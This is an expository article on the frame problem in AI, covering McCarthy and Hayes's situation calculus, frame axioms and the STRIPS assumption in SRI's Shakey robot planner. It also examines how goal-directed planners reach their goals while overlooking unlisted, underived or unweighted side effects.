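# The frame problem and planning programs that overlook side effects

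## How a planning program can reach its goal and miss what else it did

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program starts with a description of the current situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that would achieve the goal. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered the frame problem when writing these descriptions in logic. Stating what an action changes does not establish what stays the same, and listing everything that stays the same takes an enormous number of statements. Philosophers later borrowed the name for a broader puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes as how anyone decides on the basis of what is relevant without first considering everything that is not. Both problems are related to a practical failing of planning programs,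 which can achieve their goal and still miss consequences that nobody wrote down.

The early planners belonged to symbolic, or "classical", AI, which stored knowledge as explicit, sentence-like statements and drew conclusions from them by rule. These programs mostly did not learn facts about the world from data, so they relied on what people typed in and what they could deduce from it. McCarthy had set out the approach a decade earlier in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), arguing that a program can learn something only if it can first be told it. He defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows.

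MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on bacterial infections, shows how narrow the typed-in knowledge could be. Within its specialty it scored about as well as experts. But McCarthy (1984) pointed out in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that it had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics but none for illness or death. If a user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. Adding the missing knowledge was slow. The Cyc project, which began in Texas in 1984, aimed to record about 100 million everyday facts, such as that water flows downhill. Gryz (2013) reports in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* that as many as 30 people at a time entered the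 facts by hand, and that after six years they had entered more than one million.

### What a planner searches through

A planner represents the world with fluents, which are facts that can change, such as "the lamp is on" or "the box is in the hall." A state specifies whether each fluent is true or false. It is usually written as the set of true fluents, and any fluent missing from the set counts as false.

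An action has three parts. Its preconditions are the fluents that must be true before anyone can perform it, its add list holds the fluents it makes true, and its delete list holds the fluents it makes false. If the preconditions of action $a$ hold in state $s$, the next state is

$$\gamma(s,a) = (s \setminus \mathrm{Del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{Add}(a).$$

To work out the state after an action, the planner takes the old state, removes what is on the action's delete list, adds what is on its add list, and keeps the rest. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is possible in the state produced by the one before it, and the last state satisfies the goal. This format comes from STRIPS, a 1971 planner. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) still defines a planning task by the same four ingredients: fluents, actions, an initial state and a goal.

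The program plans using descriptions of states of the world, which Fikes and Nilsson (1971) called "world models" in *STRIPS*. They described planning as a search through a space of world models for one in which the goal holds. They also cautioned against confusing the operator, which rewrites the description during planning, with the action routine, which makes the robot move. A plan is correct by the planner's standard if it works in the description, but whether it works in the actual room depends on how well the description matches the room.

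Classical planning assumes a finite world with a single actor, where nothing happens unless that actor does it, every action has one certain outcome, and the planner knows the whole state. Nau (2025) lists these assumptions in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, a set of lecture slides for a current planning textbook. Most real environments violate them, but Nau considers the resulting prediction errors acceptable when they are infrequent and their consequences are not severe.

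In one of his examples, a robot is at dock 2 carrying container 1. A second container is also at dock 2, and dock 1 is adjacent. The goal is for container 1 to be at dock 1, which the robot can achieve by moving there and putting the container down. These two actions also change the robot's location and empty its cargo space, and neither change was part of the goal.

### A goal is a condition

Another plan for the same task has three actions: the robot makes the delivery and then drives back to dock 2, which leaves less of the world altered. But a planner that minimizes the number of actions will return the shorter plan, which leaves the robot at dock 1. So will a planner that minimizes total action cost, if every action has the same cost. Length and cost are the standard criteria for choosing between plans, and neither measures the final state of anything outside the goal.

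A planning program can reach its goal and overlook side effects because the goal test checks only the facts listed in the goal. Formally, a goal is a set $G$ of fluents, and a goal state is any state $s$ with $G \subseteq s$, whatever else is true in $s$.

Suppose a household robot's world model has ten yes-or-no facts, which gives $2^{10} = 1024$ possible states. The goal fixes only one fact, that the parcel is in the hall. The other nine might include whether the vase is whole, the front door shut, the stove off and the cat indoors. Each can be true or false, so $2^9 = 512$ states satisfy the goal. The planner treats a state in which all nine facts are as the owner would like and a state in which none of them are as complete successes. In general, a goal that fixes $k$ facts out of $n$ leaves $2^{n-k}$ goal states, so with thirty facts the parcel goal would leave more than 500 million.

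The robot could not bring about all 512 goal states, since some may be out of reach from the starting state and others may be nonsensical combinations. Any that it can reach count equally as success. The owner can narrow the goal by adding facts to it, and each added fact halves the number of goal states, starting with a drop from 512 to 256. But the owner cannot require all the other facts to stay the same, because some changes are part of the job. The robot at the docks, for example, cannot deliver its container and still be carrying it. Someone has to think of the nine facts and decide which of them matter.

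Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues brought this concern from the wider AI safety literature into classical planning in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022). They quote an earlier warning that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". They define a side effect as any change to the state that results from carrying out the plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise extend this definition to changes in the real world, which an inaccurate model may fail to predict. The wider definition is more useful here because many of the consequences that planners miss never appear in the planner's state.

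On either definition, a side effect can be harmless. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) used the term neutrally in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, where they contrasted an operator's "important effects", which the rest of the plan relies on, with its side effects. Most plans have some side effects. The first paper by Klassen and colleagues includes a test problem in which a truck must reach a factory and leaks oil on every patch of ground it touches. An ordinary planner's route made 17 changes that were not part of the goal, and any plan would have made at least 13.

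### Three ways to miss a side effect

A planning program can overlook a side effect at three points between its description of an action and its choice of a plan. The names used below for these points are not standard terms, and the literature divides the subject differently.

An *unlisted effect* is one that the action's description leaves out. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Imagine a planner whose description of "clean this patch" has a single effect, that the patch becomes clean. The planner can't derive the smear from that description, however long it computes. Because it assumes that any fact the description doesn't list as changing stays the same, it predicts that the carpet in the next room will be as clean as before. Sometimes the person who wrote the description forgot the effect, but often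 the planner's vocabulary can't express it. Klassen and colleagues observe that people usually design planning domains by hand for a particular task and leave out the symbols that many side effects would need.

An *underived effect* follows from information the program has, but the program never works it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard when there is a spoon in the cup. If the robot's database records that the spoon is in the cup and contains the rule that things travel with their container, the program can easily deduce the spoon's new position. But if it doesn't make the deduction, the database will still list the spoon as being in the cupboard. People fail in the same way. A chess novice can see every piece and know how each one moves, but still overlook what a move will lead to.

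An *unweighted effect* is one that the program predicts correctly but that does not affect its choice of plan. Suppose a self-driving car's model predicts that driving through a puddle at full speed will soak the people on the pavement. If the objective is the shortest travel time, the fast route through the puddle is still the best plan. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) give the puddle example in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* and attribute the problem to a model that does not account for how undesirable splashing is. Similarly, they note that a robot may observe the scratch it has made on a wall but have no information that scratches are bad.

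If a car controlled by a planning program splashes a pedestrian, the pedestrian can't tell which of three failures caused it. The program's model may have had no entry for splashes, the program may have had the facts about water and speed without combining them, or it may have predicted the splash exactly but given it no weight. Each failure needs a different fix. The first needs a better description of the action, and the second needs more inference or better-aimed inference. The third needs a change to the objective or an added constraint against harm. Improving only the description would make the program's predictions more accurate, but it would not make the program avoid effects that it gives no weight.

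The second Klassen paper lists six situations in which a person may give a planner an incomplete goal. In two of them, the model either has no vocabulary for the side effect or wrongly implies that it is impossible, so the effect is unlisted. In most of the others, the person does not think of the vase, does not know which fluents the model contains, or expects the machine to fill in the obvious as a human helper would. If the model predicts the damage in such a case, the effect is unweighted. None of the six situations matches an underived effect, because a program using the plain STRIPS format computes the next state by deleting some facts and adding others, which leaves nothing to deduce. Underived effects become possible once a program also holds general rules, like the one about containers.

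### Side effects that defeat the goal and side effects that leave it standing

Discussions of the frame problem often conflate two outcomes of an overlooked side effect. In one, the side effect defeats the program's goal, as when the robot in a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett rescues its battery on a wagon that also holds a bomb. In the other, the program reaches its goal but harms something else, as when a car arrives on time but splashes pedestrians on the way.

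Saisubramanian and colleagues call this difference "exclusivity" in their classification of harmful side effects, which separates side effects that prevent the agent from completing its task from those that do not. They judge the first kind relatively easy to identify and the second typically difficult to identify at design time. For example, Nau gives a short procedure for executing a plan, with an optional line that reports failure if the final state is not a goal state. This check can detect a lost battery but not a wet pedestrian, because the final state is still a goal state when the pedestrian gets wet.

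Harm of the second kind tends to occur when the machine meets conditions its designers did not anticipate. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that this problem emerged only after the product reached Asia. A test of whether the machine picks up dust need not have revealed it.

A planner that correctly predicts the loss of its own goal will reject the plan, because the predicted final state fails the goal test. So when a side effect defeats the goal, it was usually unlisted or underived. A planner can also miss a loss that comes after the plan's last action, because it tests the goal only in the final state. Unweighted effects, by contrast, almost always leave the goal intact, so better prediction doesn't prevent them. A planner with a perfect model of the world would stop destroying its own battery but would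 still drive through puddles.

Planning researchers had little reason to notice the second problem. As the second Klassen paper explains, the same people usually wrote the model and the goal together, so the goal covered exactly the parts of the modelled state that anyone wanted changed or preserved. The field's standard benchmarks, such as those of the International Planning Competition, also treat the goal as a complete statement of what people want, so a plan that reaches the goal loses no points for breaking the vase.

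## The original frame problem: stating what an action leaves unchanged

A planner that uses add and delete lists makes the next state by copying the old one and editing it, so every fact it doesn't edit stays the same. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, in formal logic, that a course of action will achieve its goal. Such a program has no copied state to edit. It can use a fact about the next moment only if that fact follows from the premises, even when the action leaves the fact unchanged.

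McCarthy and Hayes split intelligence into an "epistemological" part, which represents the world so that solutions follow from the stored facts, and a "heuristic" part, which finds the solutions. They set aside the heuristic part, where most AI work had gone. They described a "Missouri program", with the motto "Show me", that would only check proofs an experimenter gave it step by step and would not look for plans itself. When their own example failed, a better search method would not have helped, because the answer did not follow from the premises.

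### Situations, fluents and results

In the situation calculus, McCarthy's notation for facts about actions, a *situation* is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so a program holds only some facts about each. It can also hold facts about situations that never occur. For example, Mr. Smith can turn down an offer of $250 for his car because of what he works out about the situation in which he accepts it.

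A *fluent* is a function that takes a situation and returns a value. The fluent $\mathit{raining}(x,s)$ is true if it is raining at place $x$ in situation $s$, and $\mathit{time}(s)$ returns the time in that situation. The yes-or-no facts in a classical planner's state are true-or-false fluents.

Actions come in through $\mathit{result}(p,\sigma,s)$, which stands for the situation that comes about when person $p$ carries out action $\sigma$, starting in situation $s$. With it, McCarthy and Hayes could write rules such as this one about opening a safe:

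$$\mathit{has}(p,k,s) \wedge \mathit{fits}(k,\mathit{sf}) \wedge \mathit{at}(p,\mathit{sf},s) \rightarrow \mathit{open}(\mathit{sf}, \mathit{result}(p, \mathit{opens}(\mathit{sf},k), s))$$

If $p$ has a key $k$ that fits the safe $\mathit{sf}$, and $p$ is at the safe, then the safe is open in the situation that results from $p$ opening it with that key. The relation $\mathit{fits}$ doesn't take a situation as an argument, so a key that fits the safe fits it in every situation. The other relations do, and a fact about one situation implies nothing about another unless a rule connects the two.

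### Looking up a number and dialling it

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the frame problem while working out how to express that a person needs certain knowledge, such as the combination of a safe, to carry out a plan. In one of their examples, a caller $p$ wants to talk to $q$ by telephone and plans to look up $q$'s number in the phone book and then dial it. The starting situation is $s_0$, and the situation after the lookup is $s_1$.

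They wrote down seven premises. Five are particular facts: in $s_0$ the caller has a phone book, $q$ is listed in it, $q$ is at home, the caller has an object named Telephone, and that object is a telephone. The other two are rules. Under the lookup rule, a person who has the book and looks up a listed number knows it afterwards. Under the dialling rule, if $q$ is at home and the caller has a telephone, dialling $q$'s number puts the caller and $q$ in conversation.

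The proof that the plan works goes as follows:

1. In $s_0$ the caller has the book and $q$ is listed, so by the lookup rule the caller knows the number in $s_1$.
2. The caller dials in $s_1$. To apply the dialling rule there, the program needs $\mathit{at}(q,\mathit{home}(q),s_1)$ and $\mathit{has}(p,\mathit{Telephone},s_1)$.
3. The premises supply both facts for $s_0$, but nothing carries them over to $s_1$.

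The proof stops there because, as Schubert (1990) points out in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, the premises don't rule out the possibility that looking up a number makes the caller's telephone disappear. If telephones vanished whenever someone opened a phone book, all seven premises could still be true, but the call would never take place.

To repair the proof, McCarthy and Hayes rewrote the lookup rule. With $s'$ for the situation after the lookup, the new rule is:

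$$\begin{aligned}&\mathit{at}(q,y,s) \wedge \mathit{has}(p,x,s) \wedge \mathit{has}(p,\mathit{Book},s) \wedge \mathit{listed}(q,\mathit{Book})\\ &\quad\rightarrow \mathit{at}(q,y,s') \wedge \mathit{has}(p,x,s') \wedge \mathit{number}(q) = \mathit{idea}(p,q,s')\end{aligned}$$

The last equation means that the caller's idea of the number is correct. The two conditions before it are new, and state that $q$ is still wherever $q$ was and that the caller still has whatever the caller had. With $q$'s home for $y$ and the telephone for $x$, the dialling rule applies in $s_1$. McCarthy and Hayes called these additions "quite ad hoc". The new conditions cover what the caller has and where $q$ is, but not whether the lamp is still on or whether a third person is still in the house. A longer plan that depended on either would fail in the same way.

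Schubert also objects that the repaired rule is implausible in a world with other people, since $q$ may go out while the caller is turning the pages. The rule is safe only if nobody but the caller acts, which is the single-actor assumption that classical planning later made explicit.

### Painting an object and then moving it

McCarthy later conceded, in *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), that the 1969 paper had not explained the problem clearly enough. The example that he and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy use is simpler, because it leaves out knowledge and telephones. It has two actions, painting and moving, and one statement of what each does:

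$$\mathit{colour}(x, \mathit{result}(\mathit{paint}(x,c),s)) = c$$
$$\mathit{position}(x, \mathit{result}(\mathit{move}(x,l),s)) = l$$

Object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The program can prove that A ends up in the garden, but not that A is still blue. The statement about painting gives A's colour only in the situation right after the painting, and the move produces a new situation. If moving an object always turned it red, the statements about painting and moving would both still be true, so they can't imply that A is blue at the end.

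Two *frame axioms*, statements that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged, close the gap:

$$\mathit{colour}(x, \mathit{result}(\mathit{move}(x,l),s)) = \mathit{colour}(x,s)$$
$$\mathit{position}(x, \mathit{result}(\mathit{paint}(x,c),s)) = \mathit{position}(x,s)$$

By the first axiom, A is still blue after the move. The program doesn't need the second axiom here, because the move sets A's position anyway. If the owner moved A first and painted it afterwards, the program would need the second axiom instead of the first. With several objects, the program also needs axioms establishing that moving one block leaves the other blocks where they were and that painting one leaves the colours of the others unchanged. McCarthy's version for blocks has four frame axioms for two actions and two properties.

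Frame axioms can also be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of moving an object into a pot of paint. Without the first frame axiom, the program could conclude nothing about the object's colour after a move. With it, the program can prove that the colour hasn't changed, but if the object has landed in the paint, that conclusion is false even though the proof is valid. Whoever wrote the axiom ruled out a side effect without having thought of it. McCarthy and Hayes wanted an easy way for a program to conclude that nothing else had changed, and a planner that knocks over a vase it has no description of already concludes this. So solving the original frame problem would not by itself make a planner notice more side effects.

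### How many statements it takes

McCarthy and Hayes estimated that they might have to write down $mn$ such conditions for $n$ actions and $m$ fluents. The exact number is a little lower, because an action needs no frame axiom for a fluent it changes. If each action changes $k$ fluents, there are $nk$ statements of change and $n(m-k)$ statements of no change.

A household robot with 20 actions and 50 fluents has 1,000 pairs of an action and a fluent. If each action changes three fluents, 60 pairs need a statement of what changes, and the other 940 need a frame axiom stating that the action leaves the fluent unchanged. Doubling both numbers, to 40 actions and 100 fluents, doubles the statements of change to 120 but more than quadruples the frame axioms, to 3,880. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 fluents, which is still modest for everyday knowledge, there would be 3,000 statements of change and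 almost ten million frame axioms.

In an earlier draft of *The Frame Problem Today*, McCarthy accepted that somebody could write out the axioms for a small domain, but he thought doing this for a general database of common sense was "unreasonable and even infeasible." He also thought it was unnecessary, because people aren't conscious of knowing large numbers of such facts and don't recite them when they tell someone else what an action does.

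McCarthy also wanted programs that could take in one fact at a time, as people do, and combine it with what they already knew. Frame axioms make this difficult. If the robot's owner wants to add the fluent "the floor is wet" to a database with 20 actions, the owner has to write, for each action, either how it affects the floor's wetness or that it doesn't.

In 1987, Hayes gave a short definition of the problem, which Schubert quotes. Hayes wrote that one feels there should be some economical and principled way to state what an action changes without listing everything it doesn't, "yet there doesn't seem to be any other way to do it."

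### The ways out they sketched

McCarthy and Hayes first proposed to attach a number of fluents to a "frame". The description of an action would name the fluents that change, and the program would presume that all the others in the frame stay as they are. STRIPS adopted much the same presumption two years later. They borrowed the idea from programming, where an assignment such as

$$\mathit{location}(p) := y$$

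gives one variable a new value and leaves every other variable alone. To allow for a person who can't get to $y$, they replaced the right-hand side with $\mathit{tryfor}(y,x)$, which equals the starting place $x$ if something bars the way.

McCarthy's 1987 paper works this out in logic. Write $a(v,w,s)$ for the situation that results from giving fluent $v$ the value $w$ in situation $s$, and $c(v,s)$ for the value that $v$ has in $s$. One general axiom then does the work of the 940:

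$$v_1 \neq v \rightarrow c(v_1, a(v,w,s)) = c(v_1,s)$$

Every fluent keeps its old value except the one to which the action assigns a new value. The description of painting then only has to state that it assigns a colour, but the program must be able to prove that two fluents are different, for instance that the colour of A is not the same fluent as the location of A. McCarthy maintained that the number of statements required for this need only grow in proportion to the number of fluents, although it might seem to take one for every pair. He left it to the reader to show how.

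McCarthy and Hayes mentioned a harder difficulty but did not pursue it. Parts of a situation that change independently in some circumstances depend on each other in others. For example, a spoon's position depends on a teacup's only while the spoon is in the cup. McCarthy's notes *The Frame Problem in the 1980s* (1980) give another example, in which someone reports that Pat went from Palo Alto to Boston. Whether Pat's car and clothes went too depends on whether Pat moved house or took a trip, so no fixed list of changed fluents fits the action "go to Boston".

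The other proposal was to let the program draw conclusions that it might have to give up. McCarthy and Hayes introduced three operators, *normally*, *consistent* and *probably*, linked by a rule:

$$\mathit{normally}(\Phi),\ \mathit{consistent}(\Phi) \vdash \mathit{probably}(\Phi)$$

McCarthy and Hayes proposed a rule that lets a program conclude that $\Phi$ is probably true if $\Phi$ is normally true and nothing already in the program's list of sentences contradicts it. They designed the rule for the endless list of mishaps that can stop a telephone call, but suggested that it might also handle many of the problems that led them to introduce frames. For example, a person normally still has a telephone after looking up a number, so unless the program's sentences contradict this, it can conclude that the caller probably still has one. The idea anticipates the non-monotonic logics of the 1980s.

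The rule depends on checking that a sentence is consistent with a set of others, and no general procedure can establish this in every case. McCarthy and Hayes recognised that their rule was therefore not computable as it stood, and suggested relying on what a particular proof procedure could show. They also expected the program to sometimes conclude both "probably $\Phi$" and "probably not $\Phi$", which should set off a search for the contradiction. They warned that these ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless".

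McCarthy and Hayes mentioned one more approach in a discussion of counterfactuals, based on work by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. The program would carry every fluent over to the new situation and add the action's effects. If an object had been moved between the house and the garden, the new situation would place it in both. The program would then use Rescher's theory to restore consistency by dropping some statements, and the dropped statements would show what the action had changed. McCarthy and Hayes had not investigated this in detail.

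### The name

The word "frame" came from the coordinate frames of geometry, where a point can get a new value on one axis and keep its values on the others. McCarthy later thought that "persistence problem", a name some researchers had begun to use, might have been better. The original name could be interpreted in other ways. In *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems*, Raphael (1970) described the problem as creating and maintaining an appropriate "frame of reference" at each stage of solving a problem. This is a broader task than avoiding having to list everything an action leaves unchanged. He had no solution and invited readers to suggest additions and improvements.

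Marvin Minsky's *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974) uses "frame" in a different sense, for a data structure that describes a familiar type of situation, such as a children's birthday party. A program that met such a situation would fetch the frame from memory and adjust its details to fit. Minsky was proposing a way to organise knowledge, and his frames have no special connection with the frame problem.

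### Writing the facts down and computing with them

A database that contains every frame axiom it needs can still be slow to use. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the *representational* frame problem, which is the effort of specifying what actions leave unchanged, from the *inferential* frame problem, which is the effort of computing it.

His example is a murder. A nephew pours poisoned milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it and dies. Under the rule about drinking, a living person who drinks something poisoned is no longer alive afterwards. To apply this rule, the program must prove that the aunt was alive when she drank, but it is given only that she was alive before her nephew poured the milk. It therefore needs a frame axiom stating that people survive the mixing of substances, which it must apply to the aunt. The program must carry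 each fact the proof needs past each intervening action separately. If the last step of a 20-step plan depends on ten facts about the starting situation, the program must apply frame axioms 190 times to carry those ten facts past 19 actions.

Robot builders ran into this problem early. In *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables* (1970), Raphael listed the disadvantages of an early robot system that planned by proving theorems about situations. One was that the system had to re-establish all the unchanged and irrelevant properties of the world after every change of state.

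The AI researcher Drew McDermott saw this as an objection to logic in general, complaining that most steps of such a proof would go into showing that something was still true. McCarthy replied in *The Frame Problem Today* that the length of the proof depends on what the program can reason about. Suppose a robot carries out 1,000 actions, all of them block moves, and needs to know whether a block has kept its colour. If the program reasons about one action at a time, the proof may need 1,000 steps. But a program that can reason about whole sequences of actions and whole sets of fluents could prove once that moving blocks changes only their locations, and the colour would then follow in a single step. McCarthy admitted that this went beyond any AI program or set of axioms of the time, and that the shortcut relies on actions falling into natural classes. If it were random which actions affected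 which fluents, a program might have to trace every fluent through the whole sequence, although people could not easily answer the question in that case either.

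## STRIPS and Shakey: assuming that nothing else changes

While McCarthy and Hayes were sketching solutions to the frame problem, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) needed a way to plan a mobile robot's actions. Their first planner proved theorems about situations and relied on frame axioms. Its successor, STRIPS, dropped the axioms and assumed that any fact not mentioned in an action's description stayed the same. Most classical planners since have made the same assumption.

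### Green's theorem-proving planner

Cordell Green's planner ran on QA3, a program that proved theorems in first-order logic. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, gives an example with an object $o$ that starts at $b$ in situation $s_1$. Two axioms describe what pushing does:

$$\mathit{at}(o,b,s) \rightarrow \mathit{at}(o,c,\mathit{push}(o,b,c,s))$$
$$\mathit{at}(o,c,s) \rightarrow \mathit{at}(o,d,\mathit{push}(o,c,d,s))$$

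To get the object to $d$, the user asks QA3 to prove that there is a situation in which the object is at $d$. The proof has to construct that situation, and it comes up with

$$s = \mathit{push}(o,c,d,\mathit{push}(o,b,c,s_1)).$$

Read from the inside out, this is the plan: push the object from $b$ to $c$, then from $c$ to $d$.

This proof needs no frame axiom, because the first push establishes the only fact that the second requires. For the robot's other objects, Green added an axiom stating that everything except the pushed object stays where it was. He pointed out that this isn't always true, since the pushed object might strike another one and move it. He treated his axioms as approximations and expected the robot to correct for errors. It would push, back up, look at where the object had ended up, and plan again if the object was in the wrong place. This check covered only the pushed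 object, so the robot might not discover that another object had moved until it ran into it.

In an October 1970 note, Fikes and Nilsson identified two drawbacks in Green's system. One was that QA3 mixed two searches, one through sequences of actions and another through the steps of a proof about a single situation, which made it grossly inefficient. They considered the other drawback, the frame axioms, more serious. For example, the system needed this axiom for the action of going from $y$ to $z$:

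$$\mathit{object}(u,s) \wedge \mathit{at}(u,x,s) \rightarrow \mathit{at}(u,x,\mathit{goto}(y,z,s))$$

In *Research and Applications*, SRI's report to NASA on the year's work, Raphael (1970) described planning with QA3 as "extremely inefficient in all but the most trivial situations" and attributed this mainly to the frame problem. Green's program could not find the four actions needed to gather three boxes in one place, though it solved a simpler version that needed two.

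### How STRIPS plans

STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, describes one moment at a time. Its world model is a set of logical formulas such as $\mathit{at}(\mathit{Box1},b)$, with no situation attached. Each operator has a precondition, a delete list and an add list. In their 1971 paper, Fikes and Nilsson give this operator for pushing object $k$ from $m$ to $n$, where $\mathit{atr}$ is the robot's own location:

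| Part of $\mathit{push}(k,m,n)$ | Formulas |
|---|---|
| Precondition | $\mathit{atr}(m) \wedge \mathit{at}(k,m)$ |
| Delete list | $\mathit{atr}(m)$, $\mathit{at}(k,m)$ |
| Add list | $\mathit{atr}(n)$, $\mathit{at}(k,n)$ |

STRIPS still contains a theorem prover, but uses it only within a single world model, to check whether an operator's precondition or the goal follows from that model's formulas. It needs no proof to move from one model to the next, because a separate routine applies the operator's add and delete lists.

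The 1970 note states the rule that replaces the frame axioms. An operator's description names the relations that the operator affects, and STRIPS will "assume that the unnamed relations remain valid in the new world model." In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) called this the "STRIPS assumption" and restated it as the assumption that an operator affects only those aspects of the world that its two lists mention. The 1970 wording tells us which formulas the program keeps, whereas the 1993 wording is a claim about the world, so a program can follow the rule exactly even when an operator has effects that its lists omit.

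McCarthy later wrote the rule as a single axiom in *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus* (1985). Let $\mathit{db}(p,s)$ mean that statement $p$ is in the database for situation $s$. If the precondition of action $a$ holds, then

$$\mathit{db}(p,\mathit{result}(a,s)) \leftrightarrow (\mathit{db}(p,s) \wedge \neg\mathit{deleted}(p,a,s)) \vee \mathit{add}(p,a,s).$$

A statement is in the next database if it was in the last one and the action didn't delete it, or if the action added it. McCarthy also explained why this caused no trouble in his example, where the database recorded only which block was on which. Those statements were independent, so the program could add or delete any of them without affecting the others.

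STRIPS chooses actions by means-ends analysis, a method from an earlier program called the General Problem Solver. In the task that Green's program could not solve, the robot is at $a$, the three boxes are at $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the goal is to have all three boxes in the same place. The theorem prover first tries to prove that the goal already holds, and fails. STRIPS treats the unfinished proof as the difference between the current model and the goal, and looks for an operator whose add list would let the proof continue. One such operator pushes box 2 to $b$. Its precondition is that the robot is where box 2 is, so STRIPS makes that a subgoal and finds that going to $c$ achieves it. It then applies both operators to the model and returns to the original goal. The finished plan is to go to $c$, push box 2 to $b$, go to $d$, and push box 3 to $b$.

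When STRIPS picks a candidate operator, it checks only the operator's add list. Fikes and Nilsson acknowledged in 1993 that this is just a heuristic, because the operator may delete a fact that the unfinished proof was using. STRIPS detects the deletion when it retries the proof in the new model.

### Pushing a box with a cup on it

Suppose a cup is standing on box 1, and the robot pushes the box from $b$ to $c$. The model starts with four facts: the robot is at $b$, the box is at $b$, the cup is at $b$, and the cup is on the box. STRIPS proceeds as follows:

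1. It proves the precondition, since the robot and the box are both at $b$.
2. It deletes $\mathit{atr}(b)$ and $\mathit{at}(\mathit{Box1},b)$.
3. It adds $\mathit{atr}(c)$ and $\mathit{at}(\mathit{Box1},c)$.
4. It keeps everything else, including $\mathit{at}(\mathit{Cup},b)$ and $\mathit{on}(\mathit{Cup},\mathit{Box1})$.

If the cup keeps its balance, the result is:

| Fact | Before the push | In the model afterwards | In the room afterwards |
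|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's location | $b$ | $c$ | $c$ |
| Box's location | $b$ | $c$ | $c$ |
| Cup's location | $b$ | $b$ | $c$ |
| What the cup is on | the box | the box | the box |

The model now has the cup on the box, but the two in different places. STRIPS does not detect the error, because none of its formulas require an object to be in the same place as whatever it is on. If the next task is to go to the cup, STRIPS will send the robot back to $b$. If the cup fell off, the model would also be wrong about what it is on.

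Because the cup's movement is an unlisted effect, STRIPS can also miss a useful plan. Suppose the robot and the box are back at $b$, with the cup on top of the box, and someone wants the cup at $c$. Pushing the box to $c$ would bring the cup along, but the add list for pushing the box doesn't mention the cup. STRIPS would instead plan to push the cup itself, since the description of pushing requires only that the robot and the cup be in the same place.

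Raphael described nearly the same case in an appendix to the SRI report, with a second box in place of the cup. He considered having each operator specify which facts it changes, but found this insufficient because the model might also contain the derived fact that the upper box is at $b$, which becomes false when the robot pushes the lower box away. The next appendix, the note on STRIPS, adopts the same procedure with a partial repair.

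### Tying derived facts to primitive ones

Fikes and Nilsson's repair divides the model into primitive facts, such as the locations of boxes, and facts derived from them. If one box is at $x$ and another is a short distance away, STRIPS can derive that they are next to each other and store this in the model, along with the primitive facts it depends on. The delete list then only has to include primitive facts. Before using the derived conclusion, STRIPS checks that both locations are still in the model. If the robot has pushed one box away, its old location has been deleted, so STRIPS no longer relies on the conclusion.

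This doesn't help with the cup, because location is one of the primitive relations. Someone entered the cup's location, $b$, directly, so it doesn't depend on any other fact. A programmer could instead have the program derive the cup's location from the box's. Deleting the box's old location would then invalidate the cup's old location too, but the program would still need a law that the cup moves with the box to work out where the cup is now. The repair only withdraws old facts, so it can't add a new one, such as that the box scratched the floor on its way.

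The task descriptions for the 1971 paper list the "next to" facts by hand. Pushing one item up to another deletes every fact about what the pushed item was next to, using a wildcard in place of the neighbour's name. It also deletes the pushed item's old coordinates without adding new ones, so the model records what the item is beside but no longer where it is. The paper defines the delete list as containing whatever *might* no longer be true, so a cautious programmer could use a wildcard to delete the location of everything at $b$ when the robot pushes a box away. The model would then no longer contain a false location for the cup, but it would also lose the locations of objects at $b$ that hadn't moved.

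### Shakey's rooms

The robot was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, an optical range-finder and touch-sensitive feelers. The camera shook so much when the cart moved that the team called the robot Shakey. It had no arm, but it could drive through doorways and push large boxes around a few rooms. Green described the objects in those rooms as roughly as big as the robot.

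The tasks in the 1971 paper take place in four rooms off a corridor, with three boxes and a light switch. The initial model has 29 formulas for facts such as which door connects which rooms, which items are boxes and which can be pushed. The operators can delete only seven: the coordinates of the three boxes and of the robot, which room the robot is in, whether it is on the floor, and whether the light is off. Fikes and Nilsson built STRIPS on the assumption that operators leave most of the initial model unchanged, which they considered "certainly true" of their robot problems.

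In one task, the robot has to turn on a light that is too high for it to reach. STRIPS planned for the robot to go to a box, climb onto it, climb off, push it to the switch, climb on again and turn on the light. The first climb is pointless, and the real Shakey could neither climb nor work a switch. But the plan shows why the assumption is convenient. The delete lists for climbing onto and off a box don't include the fact that the robot is next to the box, so STRIPS still treats this as true after the robot climbs down. The planner therefore doesn't have to re-establish the robot's position before the robot starts pushing.

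The assumption suited these rooms because they contained little to disturb. The boxes stood on the floor with nothing on top of them, and the robot could do little except drive and push. Fikes and Nilsson later listed the other simplifications: only one action could occur at a time, nothing changed except through the planned actions, and actions were effectively instantaneous. But one box could still bump into another, as Green had warned.

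### What the robot checked while carrying out a plan

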